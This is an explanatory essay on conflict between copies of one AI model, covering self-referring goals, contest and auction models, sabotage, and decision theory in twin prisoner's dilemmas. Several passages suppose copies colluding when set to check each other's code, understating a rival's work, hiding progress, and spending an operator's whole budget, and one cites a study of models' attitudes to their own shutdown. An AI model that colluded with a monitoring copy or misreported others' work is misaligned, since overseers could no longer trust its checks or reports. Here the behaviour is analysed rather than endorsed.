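# Conflict between copies of an AI whose goals cannot all be met

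## When are the goals of two copies incompatible?

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the high cost of training over millions of running instances. Many of these instances never interact, but others work in the same codebase, draw on the same budget or bargain for different customers, and these can interfere with each other.

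Two copies of a model had the same training and so presumably have the same goals, but those goals can still be incompatible. Having "the same goal" can mean describing the goal in the same words or being satisfied by the same outcome. Two runners in a final would both say "I want to win", but if one wins, the other does not get what she wanted.

A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. It has the same weights as the other copies but its own context (the text it is working from) and instructions. A version is an earlier or later model in the same line, or a snapshot of the same model from a different point in its training.

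### What makes two AIs "the same"

People who work on AI safety use the word "same" loosely, and the blog post *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes several meanings. Two outputs may come from identical weights, or only from the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training) with different fine-tuning afterwards. They may share context, activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads), or a memory, such as a searchable store of notes. They may also share a single reward, the score that reinforcement learning uses to adjust the weights, or have the same role in training. In a debate between AIs, for example, the two debaters have the same kind of incentive, while a judge running on the same weights has a different one.

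Two copies can share weights and still have different goals. The post imagines one model playing a game as three characters, red, blue and green, each with its own objective. Training adjusts each character's moves according to that character's reward. All three run on the same weights and even share activations, yet nothing in the training directly rewards a red move for helping green. Whether copies have incompatible goals therefore depends much more on their rewards and instructions than on whether they share weights.

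Philosophers have other candidates for the "self" of an AI. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) recounts a scheme with six: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the model together with the software around it. One view locates the mind in a persona that many instances display at once. Awkwardly for this view, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that simultaneous instances of one persona can hold contradictory beliefs. They can presumably hold contradictory goals too, which is a good reason to ascribe goals to each copy separately.

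### Goals that name their holder

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess, until he realised that he was that shopper. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) asks what had changed. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which also uses "I". Perry concluded that people can be in the same belief state and still believe different things. Every shopper who thinks "I am making a mess" will check their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintained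 that some words work this way.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extended the point to desire. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Suppose both like their world as it is. If one of them now comes to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he has a new desire, but he does not want the world to be any different. On Lewis's account, he wants to have a certain property himself. Philosophers call such a self-referring desire *de se* ("of oneself") or indexical. An impersonal goal, by contrast, concerns the state of the world, and it is met no matter which copy brings that state about.

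Suppose two copies are both told "make sure that you win". If Perry's account of belief extends to desire, the copies are in the same state but want different things. On Lewis's account they want the same thing, the property of being the winner, and only one of them can have it. The accounts differ in how they classify the desires, but the copies' goals conflict on both. If both copies were instead told "make sure that copy 2 wins", they could work towards that goal together, even though it mentions only one of them. The first instruction creates a conflict because each copy takes "you" to mean itself.

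Suppose two copies share a workshop with enough wire for one paperclip. If both want a paperclip to exist, either can make it and both goals are met. But if each wants to be the one who makes it, their goals are incompatible, because one copy's success means the other's failure.

Self-reference alone does not make goals incompatible, however. If there is a second length of wire, two copies that each want to make a paperclip can both do so. Impersonal goals can also easily conflict if they differ.

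| | Both copies can succeed | Only one copy can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal names its holder | "That I make a paperclip", with wire for two | "That I am the one who made the only paperclip" |
| Goal is impersonal | "That a paperclip exists", held by both | "That this wire becomes a paperclip" against "that it becomes a staple" |

So far, "I" has meant the running process, but a language model could use the word differently. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the stable preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments. Hao and Ho then described a second deployment with identical parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. The original models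 said yes in fewer than 1% of answers. After fine-tuning, the rate was 70% for models trained on the weights definition, 80% for the goal definition, 83% for the preference definition and 0% for the instance definition. Answers about shutdown followed the same pattern. When an identical deployment was to take over the work, the weights-trained models approved their own shutdown 74% of the time, compared with 11% for the instance-trained models. Approval among the weights-trained models fell to 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model.

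If copies took "I" to mean the weights, each would count any copy's victory as its own, and "that I win" would be a goal they shared. The figure for the original models suggests that models do not usually read "I" this way, and that a model told "you must win" will take "you" to mean its own process. This evidence is only suggestive, because Hao and Ho collected choices in hypothetical scenarios, none of which offered a prize. Whether ordinary training gives models self-referring goals without such an instruction is a separate question.

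### When everyone pursues their own aim

When agents have different aims, each pursuing its own can leave everyone's aims less well achieved. Parfit (1984) defines this problem precisely in *Reasons and Persons*. He calls a theory about how to act agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims, as "do what is best for yourself" does. An agent-relative theory is directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone follows it successfully, each agent's aims will be less well achieved than if no one had.

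An agent-neutral theory cannot fail in this way. If several agents together produce the best outcome by the standard they share, none of them could have improved the outcome by acting differently, so each has followed the theory successfully.

Two people with separate aims can each do what is best for his own aim and leave both aims worse off. Suppose each can either promote his own aim or promote the other's more effectively. Whatever the other does, each serves his own aim better by promoting it himself. But if both do that, both aims fare worse than if each had helped the other. The familiar case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both prisoners confess, each gets 10 years. If both stay silent, each gets 2. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12. Confessing saves each prisoner 2 years whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve 16 more years in total than if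 both stay silent.

Parfit lists three conditions under which the simplest cases arise: the theory gives agents different aims, each agent's success depends partly on what the others do, and no agent's choice affects the others' choices. Copies with self-referring goals clearly meet the first two. It is less clear whether they meet the third, because copies that run the same reasoning tend to choose alike.

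A shared aim does not guarantee a good result, though. In another of Parfit's cases, two people share an aim, and the best outcomes require them to do different things. They may settle on a third-best outcome that neither can improve alone. Their shared aim has failed to lead them to the best outcome, although it has not led them away from it. Two copies who both reach for the wire at once are in the same position.

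### Three sources of incompatibility

Some copies conflict because each copy's goal refers to itself and only one copy can succeed, as with the goal "Be the top-ranked agent." These copies do not share a goal, although this is the case in which they most appear to. Hammond and colleagues call two agents' objectives *symmetric* when both want the same prize and only one can win it. A common interest requires *identical* preferences over outcomes, as when two teammates win a prize together or not at all.

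Other copies have incompatible goals because different users gave them instructions that cannot both be carried out. For example, one user might ask for a meeting room to be kept at 19 degrees while another asks for the same room at 23. The copies can conflict without caring about themselves, because each serves its user faithfully. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning AI agents with different people does not prevent conflict when those people's interests diverge.

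Copies with compatible tasks can still conflict over a scarce resource. For example, two copies testing unrelated programs may both need the one free test machine tonight. A second machine would resolve this conflict, but not the one between the two users who disagree about the temperature.

None of the three kinds of clash arises between copies that share a goal in the strict sense. Resources can still be scarce, but scarcity doesn't make the copies' goals conflict. If both copies want only that the whole project succeeds, both want the machine to go wherever it helps the project most. They may misjudge where that is, or both try to take it, but neither gains from the other going without.

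Increasing supply cannot relieve some kinds of scarcity. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" for goods that are scarce in this way in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In a chapter of that book, *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy everyone's desire for social distinction, exclusive access or a position of leadership. Economists and philosophers have since used the term in several ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reads Hirsch as meaning scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as Old Master paintings, whether or not their owners care about comparison. For the economist Robert Frank, comparison is central. In *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985), he observes that people know what cars their acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy, so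 the example of others influences spending on cars more than spending on insurance.

The two ideas overlap at the top of a ranking, where there is only one first place. For copies, the narrower meaning of "positional good" is the useful one, namely a good whose value lies in rank, so that not everyone can have it. An operator can often open another deployment slot for a second copy, but cannot rank both copies first.

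### One prize and three copies

Hirsch described the waste in such rivalry this way: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". For example, suppose three copies compete for one prize worth 100. Each can wait or fight, and fighting takes effort worth 20. If all three wait, the operator draws lots. If any fight, only those who fight can win, and their chances are equal. A copy's payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus any effort.

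| How many of the other two copies fight | Payoff from fighting | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 33.3 |
| One | 30 | 0 |
| Both | 13.3 | 0 |

Fighting gives a better result in every row, so all three fight and each can expect 13.3, much less than the 33.3 it would have had from the draw. Their strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own.

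In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the others' loss, so the total is fixed. The draw by lots is zero-sum because someone receives the 100 whoever wins. The fight is a costly contest, in which rivals use up effort competing for a fixed prize and so together gain less than it is worth. They use up 60 to divide 100, a dissipation of 60%. If there is no limit on their effort, rivals can, in theory, use up the whole value of the prize.

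Writers on positional goods often conflate zero-sum and win-lose games. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, objects that most real competitions for position are not zero-sum, because gains and losses seldom cancel exactly. She prefers "win-lose", which means only that one party can do better if another does worse. The distinction matters for copies because they can all lose if the total payoff shrinks.

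Parfit's test also needs care here, because self-interest defeats itself in this game only for copies that mind losing the 20. A copy that cares only about winning loses nothing it values by fighting, since its chance of the prize is one in three whether all fight or all wait. The operator then bears the whole loss, and no appeal to the copies' own interests will make them stop.

### Why exact opposition is rare

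Hammond and colleagues hold that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, the agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. This is because even a slight difference in what two agents value gives them something to trade. Suppose two copies compete for a morning slot and an evening slot on the same machine. One values the morning at 60 and the evening at 40, and the other values them the other way round. A coin toss for each slot gives each copy 50 on average, but if each gives up its claim to the slot it values less, each gets 60. With values of 51 and 49, the trade would still leave both better off.

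This argument fits copies somewhat less well. Agents with the same weights are more likely than most to value things alike, and two copies that both value the morning at 60 cannot both gain by swapping. Their contexts and tasks will often lead them to value things differently. When they don't, the copies can still gain by not fighting. The three copies above would each gain 20 by agreeing to draw lots, if each could trust the others to keep to the agreement.

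Deliberately building agents with exactly opposed goals is harder than it sounds. If one copy is rewarded for the blue that its camera records, and another for the absence of blue in its own camera, each can get the maximum reward by tampering with its own lens. Neither then has any reason to care what the other does, even though their goals seem opposed.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

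Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. They call a failure miscoordination when the agents have the same objective. In one of their experiments, two models fine-tuned from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, shared the goal of clearing the road for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American convention of yielding to the right, and the other an Indian convention of yielding to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

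Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. By this definition, the three copies that fight for the prize are in conflict, because a fair draw would have left all of them better off, but a copy that loses such a draw is not. Incompatible goals guarantee that at least one copy will be disappointed, but any waste beyond that is avoidable. Most of the trouble between rival copies is conflict in this sense.

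Collusion is cooperation where the designers wanted competition, as when sellers in a market cooperate. It matters for copies because developers sometimes deliberately set one copy against another, for instance to argue opposite sides of a question or to check each other's code. A bargain can spare contestants a wasteful fight, but a bargain between a copy that writes code and a copy that is supposed to find its flaws is what the developer was trying to prevent.

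## What does a contest for a single prize cost identical rivals?

In the example of three copies and one prize worth 100, each copy could only wait or spend exactly 20 on a fight. But most contestants can choose how hard to try. The amount they waste then depends on how effort affects their chance of winning, and game theorists have calculated it for several sets of rules.

### Effort as raffle tickets

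The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known model in 1980, thinking of lobbyists who spend money to win a government favour. It works like a raffle in which each contestant buys as many tickets as it likes, the organiser draws one, and nobody gets a refund. The tickets stand for effort, so a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

Let V be the value of the prize, n the number of rivals, x the effort of one copy and Y the combined effort of all the others. The copy's expected payoff is

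V · x/(x + Y) − x

One more unit of effort costs 1 and adds V · Y/(x + Y)² to the copy's expected winnings, so the copy does best where this gain equals 1. Since the rivals are identical, suppose that they all spend the same amount, which makes Y equal to (n − 1)x. Then

V · (n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1, and so x = (n − 1)V/n²

Each rival wins with probability 1/n and puts in effort worth (n − 1)V/n², for an expected payoff of V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n². Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, notes that this is the only equilibrium, so identical rivals who care only about their average payoff never settle on unequal efforts.

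With a prize of 100 and three copies, each copy spends 22.2 for a one-in-three chance of winning and nets 11.1 on average. Together they spend 66.7. A free lottery would give each copy 33.3 on average, three times as much.

No copy can do better by changing its effort while the others stay at 22.2. If one cuts its effort to 10, its chance of winning drops to 18% and its expected payoff to 8.4. If it raises its effort to 30, its chance rises to 40%, but its expected payoff still falls, to 10.3. An informal truce would not last, because a copy can gain by breaking it. If all three kept a promise to limit their effort to 5, each would have an expected payoff of 28.3. A copy that instead raised its effort to 21.6 while the others kept the promise would have a 68% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 46.8.

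| Number of copies | Each spends | Total loss | Each nets | Each would net in a free lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Each copy spends less as more copies compete, but the total loss rises towards 100 without reaching it. Tullock (1980, reprinted 2008) argued that rivals do not necessarily use up the whole value of a prize, contrary to what many economists had assumed, because the average cost of effort can differ from the cost of the last unit.

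The loss also depends on how much effort counts compared with luck. A common way to vary this is to raise each effort to a power r before working out the shares. If r is small, the contest is close to a lottery, and if r is large, a slight lead in effort nearly guarantees victory. Each copy's equilibrium effort becomes r(n − 1)V/n², so three copies lose 33.3 in total when r is 0.5, 66.7 when it is 1, and the full 100 when it is 1.5.

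Beyond that point the formula fails, because it would have each copy spend more than its chance of winning is worth, when the copy could spend nothing and lose nothing. Early writers conjectured that rivals might still spend more than the prize is worth when r exceeds 2. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, showed that such contests have an equilibrium in which contestants choose their effort at random, and that in no equilibrium do they on average spend more than the prize is worth.

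### When the highest effort always wins

If r grows without limit, the contest turns into an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. No fixed bid is an equilibrium. If all three copies bid 40, any of them could bid 41 and win for certain. If they all bid 100, each loses money on average and would do better to bid nothing.

The copies must therefore choose their efforts at random. Suppose the chance that a copy picks x or less is the square root of x/100. A copy that spends x then beats both rivals with probability x/100. Its expected winnings equal the x it spent, so every effort from 0 to 100 yields an average net gain of zero, and no copy has a reason to change. The average effort is 33.3, so the three copies together spend the full value of the prize on average. In any one contest they may spend much more or much less.

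Identical bidders can also behave differently from one another in equilibrium. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, point out that with four bidders there are equilibria in which one or two sometimes bid nothing. Among three copies, one could stay out while the other two each bid a random amount from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. Those two would spend 50 each on average, so the expected total loss would still be 100.

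Inequality between the bidders does reduce the waste. Suppose one of two bidders values the prize at 100 and the other at only 50. The first spends 25 on average and the second 12.5, a total of 37.5, according to the formulas in 2010 study notes on Konrad's *Strategy in Contests*. The weaker bidder will never go above 50, so the stronger one doesn't need to, and the weaker one often bids nothing. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports similar results from experiments with people. Weaker players cut back when they face stronger ones in several kinds of contest, and total effort falls as the gap widens. Among copies with equal abilities, no player is weaker, so none would cut back for this reason.

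In a war of attrition, both rivals lose something for every moment the contest lasts, and the last to quit wins. Biologists have used it to model animals that display at each other until one leaves. Suppose two copies want the same locked file, worth 100 to each, and each loses 1 per minute while waiting. In the symmetric equilibrium, each copy quits at a steady rate of 1% per minute. Waiting one more minute brings a 1% chance of winning 100, an expected gain of 1 that equals the loss from waiting. On average, the first copy quits after 50 minutes, and the two together have lost 100 by then, as much as the file is worth to either of them.

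The winner of an all-pay auction pays its full bid even if its rivals bid little, whereas the winner of a war of attrition stops paying when its rival quits. The copies are therefore willing to hold out longer, and the expected loss is again the whole prize. A war of attrition also has equilibria with no waste, in which one copy quits at once because the other is sure to outlast it. But identical copies have the same abilities, so they can't use a difference in ability to decide which of them should quit.

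### Fights that can injure the loser

The hawk-dove game grew out of *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. They explained this restraint by its benefit to the individual animal rather than to the species.

In the game, two animals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, one gets the prize and the other is injured and loses C. Each is equally likely to win, so each can expect (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets the prize and the dove gets nothing. Two doves have equal chances of getting the prize, so each can expect V/2.

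If the prize is worth more than the injury costs, being a hawk is better whatever the other does, and both fight. If V is below C, a population of hawks does badly, but so does a population of doves, because one hawk among them would win every time. The balance lies where hawks and doves do equally well. If p is the chance of meeting a hawk, this requires

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2, and so p = V/C

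If the prize is worth 100 and an injury takes away 200, each copy fights half the time. A copy that fights (a hawk) is equally likely to meet another hawk, for an expected loss of 50, or a copy that doesn't fight (a dove), for a gain of 100, so it averages 25. A dove gets nothing against a hawk and an average of 50 against another dove, so it also averages 25. If neither copy ever fought, each would average 50. Both fight in a quarter of their encounters, and each fight causes one injury of 200, so the average loss is 50 per encounter, or 25 per copy.

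The copies lose less on average when fights are more dangerous. Suppose the prize is worth 100. If an injury does 1,000 in harm, each copy fights a tenth of the time, so they clash in one encounter out of 100 and the average loss per encounter is 10. If an injury does 125 in harm, they clash in 64% of encounters and the average loss is 80. The expected loss is V²/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury, and it is highest when the two are equal. This result assumes that the copies make their random choices independently. If they always picked the same move, they would either both fight or both retreat.

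The models are easiest to compare with two copies and a prize of 100.

| Contest | Who wins | Expected total loss | What sets the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock's contest (r = 1) | Chances follow shares of effort | 50 | Number of rivals, and how much effort counts against luck |
| All-pay auction | The copy that spends most | 100 | Any lead wins, so it always pays to outbid a known rival |
| War of attrition | The copy that waits longest | 100 | Both pay until one quits, and neither has a reason to quit first |
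| Hawk-dove, injury of 200 | The hawk, or one of two equals | 50 | The prize's value relative to the cost of injury |

### Harming a rival instead of outdoing it

A contestant can also improve its chances by making a rival do worse. The labour economist Edward Lazear analysed this in 1989 for firms that promote whoever performs best. He called it sabotage, which he defined as any costly action by one worker that harms another's output. In a contest between two workers, only the difference in their results matters, so taking ten points off the rival helps as much as gaining ten. A worker whose pay depends only on his own output has no such reason to harm a colleague's.

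In the model Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) describe in *Sabotage in Contests*, a contestant keeps sabotaging until the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, equals the marginal cost, which includes hiding the act and the risk of punishment. Narrowing the gap reduces sabotage but also weakens the incentive to work. Amegashie (2013), in another review called *Sabotage in Contests*, explains Lazear's conclusion that a firm could still raise its output by narrowing the gap if sabotage was bad enough.

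The harm often consists of withholding help. Microsoft once ranked its employees against each other, with bonuses for those at the top and jobs at risk at the bottom. Chowdhury and Gürtler say employees there kept information from colleagues to stop them from getting ahead. They also describe an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which competitors graded each other's work. The graders understated their rivals' performance, and people who expected this worked less hard. Copies that check each other's work while competing for a single prize would have the same incentive to understate its quality.

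Sabotage becomes less attractive as the number of rivals grows. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, because weakening one rival also helps all the others. In Tullock's contest for a prize worth 100, suppose every copy makes its equilibrium effort and one of them can halve the effect of one rival's effort. With two copies, the saboteur's chance of winning rises from 50% to 66.7%, a gain worth 16.7. With three copies, its chance rises from 33.3% to 40%, a gain worth 6.7, and the third copy gains the same amount without sabotaging anyone. With ten copies, the saboteur gains about 0.5. If the sabotage costs 3, it is worthwhile against one or two rivals but not against nine.

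In Tullock's original model, rivals waste more in total as their number grows. Konrad's argument implies that this need not hold when rivals can sabotage each other, because the reduction in sabotage can outweigh the additional effort. With only a few rivals, however, the ability to sabotage may increase both lobbying and the share of the prize that they waste.

In several models, contestants sabotage the most able rival, who is the greatest threat. Among identical copies, no rival stands out at the start, and Chowdhury and Gürtler note that a contestant would be indifferent about which of several equal rivals to harm. But a copy that happens to get ahead during the contest can become a target. In an experiment with three-person contests, Gürtler and colleagues found that people who led before the final round suffered more sabotage, and that expecting this made people work less at the start.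 Three copies in a long race could likewise have a reason to hide their progress.

Researchers can rarely observe sabotage in workplaces, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories and sport. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that participants in a laboratory tournament put in more effort and sabotaged more when the gap between prizes was wider. Amegashie describes a study of 1,422 judo fights, in which contestants fouled considerably more often after a 2009 rule change gave them less to lose by unfairly breaking up an opponent's attack. Weaker fighters were more likely to commit these fouls, usually against stronger opponents.

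### People overspend

In laboratory contests, people usually waste even more than the models predict. Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment with Tullock's contest in 1989, with pairs of people competing for $8. In equilibrium each person spends $2, but the participants spent significantly more on average, and the amounts varied widely. Sheremeta's 2013 survey covers 30 experiments of this kind, and participants overspent significantly in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%. In some of the experiments, the average participant lost money.

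If the three copies exceeded their equilibrium effort by 72%, each would put in 38.2, for a total of 114.7. On average, each copy would be 4.9 worse off than if it had not competed.

Overspending tends to be worse in larger groups. Sheremeta reports that in an experiment by Lim and colleagues, the excess was 30% with two contestants, 61% with four and 230% with nine. The nine together therefore spent almost three times the value of the prize. Earlier work had found the same pattern across 30 contests, and Chowdhury and Marini (2024) reanalysed the pooled data in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*.

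One explanation is that people make mistakes. A thoroughly confused person might choose any amount between zero and all the money they have, and so would spend half of it on average. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium effort is 22.5. People with 60 to spend averaged 29.3 and people with 40 averaged 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 that random choice would produce. He cautions that having more money may make people more willing to spend it, even if they aren't confused.

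Wrong guesses about an opponent's spending are a less promising explanation for overspending. In a two-person contest, a player who expects the opponent to spend either more or less than the equilibrium amount does best by spending less than that amount, so wrong guesses should lead to underspending.

Some people also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. At the end of one experiment, Sheremeta offered participants a contest for a prize of zero, in which any effort would cost them money. More than 40% still made an effort, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more when the prize was real, with a modest correlation of 0.31. Dechenaux and colleagues point out that people who misjudge a contest for a prize of zero may simply misjudge other contests too.

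The enjoyment of winning is easy to add to the theory because it works like a bigger prize. If each of three copies valued winning itself at 50, on top of the prize of 100, each would spend 33.3 in equilibrium. Together they would spend 100, the full value of the prize, without any of them making a mistake.

People do not overspend in every kind of contest. In rank-order tournaments, where the best performance wins and performance is effort plus luck, average effort is close to the prediction. Dechenaux and colleagues leave open why this happens, but they suggest several possible reasons, including that people may hold back when luck plays a large part and that someone who makes no effort can still win.

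The theory is better at predicting which arrangement will waste more effort than at predicting the exact amount of waste. Sheremeta's 2018 review finds that, as the models predict, total effort rises with the size of the prize and generally with the number of contestants, and falls when luck matters more.

### Races for status

In a race for status, people compete for rank, and there need not be a single winner. Robert Frank argued that this rivalry leads people to spend too much on the goods others judge them by. If everyone bought a cheaper car, their ranking could stay the same and they would have more money for other things. But anyone who cut back alone would fall in the ranking.

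Hopkins and Kornienko turned this into a formal game in *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (2004). Their consumers have different incomes and care about both their own consumption and their rank in consumption of one visible good. In equilibrium, richer people buy more of the good, so the ranking by consumption matches the ranking by income. Everyone spends an inefficiently large amount on the good to hold the rank their income would have given them anyway.

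Greater wealth does not solve the problem. When a society becomes richer, almost everyone spends more on the visible good, and a person whose own income has not changed is worse off. Greater equality can also make the poor worse off, because when incomes are closer together, a person can move ahead of more people by spending a little more.

Copies with equal budgets are an extreme case of such equality. Their incomes don't determine their ranking in advance, and one copy could move from last place to first by spending slightly more than the others. So a race for rank between them would resemble an all-pay auction more than the orderly equilibrium of Hopkins and Kornienko.

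Rank can motivate people even when no money depends on it. Charness and colleagues paid participants a fixed wage for a task and told some of them how they ranked. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that this information improved performance significantly. But when participants could also pay to damage each other's results, some did, and people put in less effort than when they knew their rank but could not sabotage anyone. If copies of an AI care about rank as these people did, they may still compete after an operator removes the prize but keeps showing them a leaderboard.

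### How well the assumptions fit copies

Contest models usually assume that contestants are equally able, which fits copies better than people. Copies have the same weights, so none is inherently more skilled than another, although a better context or more computing time can still give one an advantage. A copy can also estimate its rivals' abilities from its own. Both features bring copies close to the symmetric case, in which no contestant gives up early because it is outmatched.

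Dechenaux and colleagues describe an experiment by Silipo in which people in patent races could cooperate. They often did when they started level, but less often when one had a head start. If the prize was small, though, their cooperation usually broke down near the finish. Copies may differ from people here too, because contestants in each model take their rivals' efforts as given, and copies that reason alike might not.

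The assumption most likely to fail is that contestants bear the cost of their own efforts. When copies care only about winning, the operator bears it instead, as in the earlier example. In other cases, copies may take part of the cost into account.

If each copy counts only a fraction k of the cost of its effort, its equilibrium effort in Tullock's contest becomes (n − 1)V/(kn²). When three copies compete for a prize worth 100 and count a tenth of the cost, each spends 222, for a total of 667. Each copy still expects to net 11.1 by its own count, as before. The rule that rivals cannot expect to lose more than the prize in equilibrium covers only the costs they count, so whoever bears the remaining costs can lose more than the prize is worth.

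The hawk-dove game changes even more abruptly. The danger of a fight deters copies only to the extent that they care about the damage. If they count only a tenth of an injury of 200, they treat it as 20, which is less than the prize, so both fight every time and the average loss rises from 50 to 200.

A copy that entirely ignores how much it spends has no reason to stop, so it will use everything its operator allows. Its budget, rather than the value of the prize, then determines the waste. Three such copies with a limit of 500 each would spend 1,500.

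The models also count all effort as waste. This suits contests in which the effort produces nothing useful, such as a fight over a locked file or three copies repeatedly asking a scheduler for the same machine. But if three copies compete to find the best solution to a problem, for example through independent attempts at a hard proof, the operator may gain from their efforts, including those of the losers. Sheremeta makes a similar point about races between firms to develop new technology, in which society may want the additional research. Whether 66.7 units of effort are a loss therefore depends on what they produce.

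## Does it help that the rivals reason alike?

The contest models assume that each copy treats its rivals' efforts as fixed and chooses its best response. Copies of the same AI have some reason to doubt this assumption. A copy that concludes it should try harder can expect the others to have read similar instructions and reached the same conclusion. Its decision does not cause theirs, so in the strict sense the copies meet Parfit's third condition, that no agent's choice affects the others' choices. But their choices will tend to match, and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should take that into account.

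### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting (confessing) whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate (stay silent) than if they both defect. In the twin version, the players know that they reason in the same way, but they decide in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Heighn, in a forum's reference entry, quotes the payoffs from the paper that introduced functional decision theory: two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, two defectors get $1,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the twin gets nothing.

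The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who reason alike should cooperate, and he called this way of thinking superrationality. If two ideal reasoners face the same problem, they will reach the same answer, and both know it. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that each player can then rule out the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. The remaining options are for both to cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, or for both to defect and get $1,000 each.

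The superrational argument for cooperating applies even if the twins don't care about each other. In a case from *Can you control the past*, a deterministic AI wants money only for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. The authorities make a perfect copy and take it far away. Under this argument, the AI should still cooperate, because its copy will do whatever it does.

Real copies match less exactly. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating but may still choose differently. The payoffs determine how likely a match must be for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff. With the payoffs above, the chance must be more than 50.05%. In the version from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors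 get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. Cooperating there means giving up 1 point so that the twin gains 2, and the chance of a match must be more than 75%.

### Causes, evidence and algorithms

The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor has already filled two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats the underlying question as how an agent's decisions should affect its beliefs about the outcomes it can expect.

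Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, taking the dependence of outcomes on acts "to be causal rather than merely evidential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). Taking both boxes cannot change their contents and always brings $1,000 more, so a causal theorist takes both. For the same reason, a causal theorist defects against a twin.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good an outcome each one gives you reason to expect. Taking only box B is strong evidence that it holds a million, and cooperating is evidence that the twin is cooperating too. An evidential theorist therefore usually takes one box and cooperates.

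The exceptions matter for copies, because a copy's choice is evidence about its twin only if the copy learns something new about itself from it. Suppose cooperating loses a copy 1 point and gives its twin 2. If the copy has already measured its own rate of cooperation, it learns nothing more about the twin from its choice, so it defects even if it follows evidential decision theory. Suppose instead that it considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. If it cooperates, it should put the chance that its twin cooperates at two thirds, and if it defects, at one third. It can then expect 1/3 of a point from cooperating and 2/3 from defecting, so it still defects. It should cooperate only if it expects its rate to be close to either 0% or 100%.

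Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places. The agent considers what would happen if that procedure gave each answer. It cooperates because its twin runs the same procedure, even if the agent already knows how it tends to behave.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to a consequence of this reasoning. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes are transparent, and a follower of functional decision theory can see the million in box B. She reasons that if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left box B empty. So she expects only $1,000 from taking both, although the million is in front of her.

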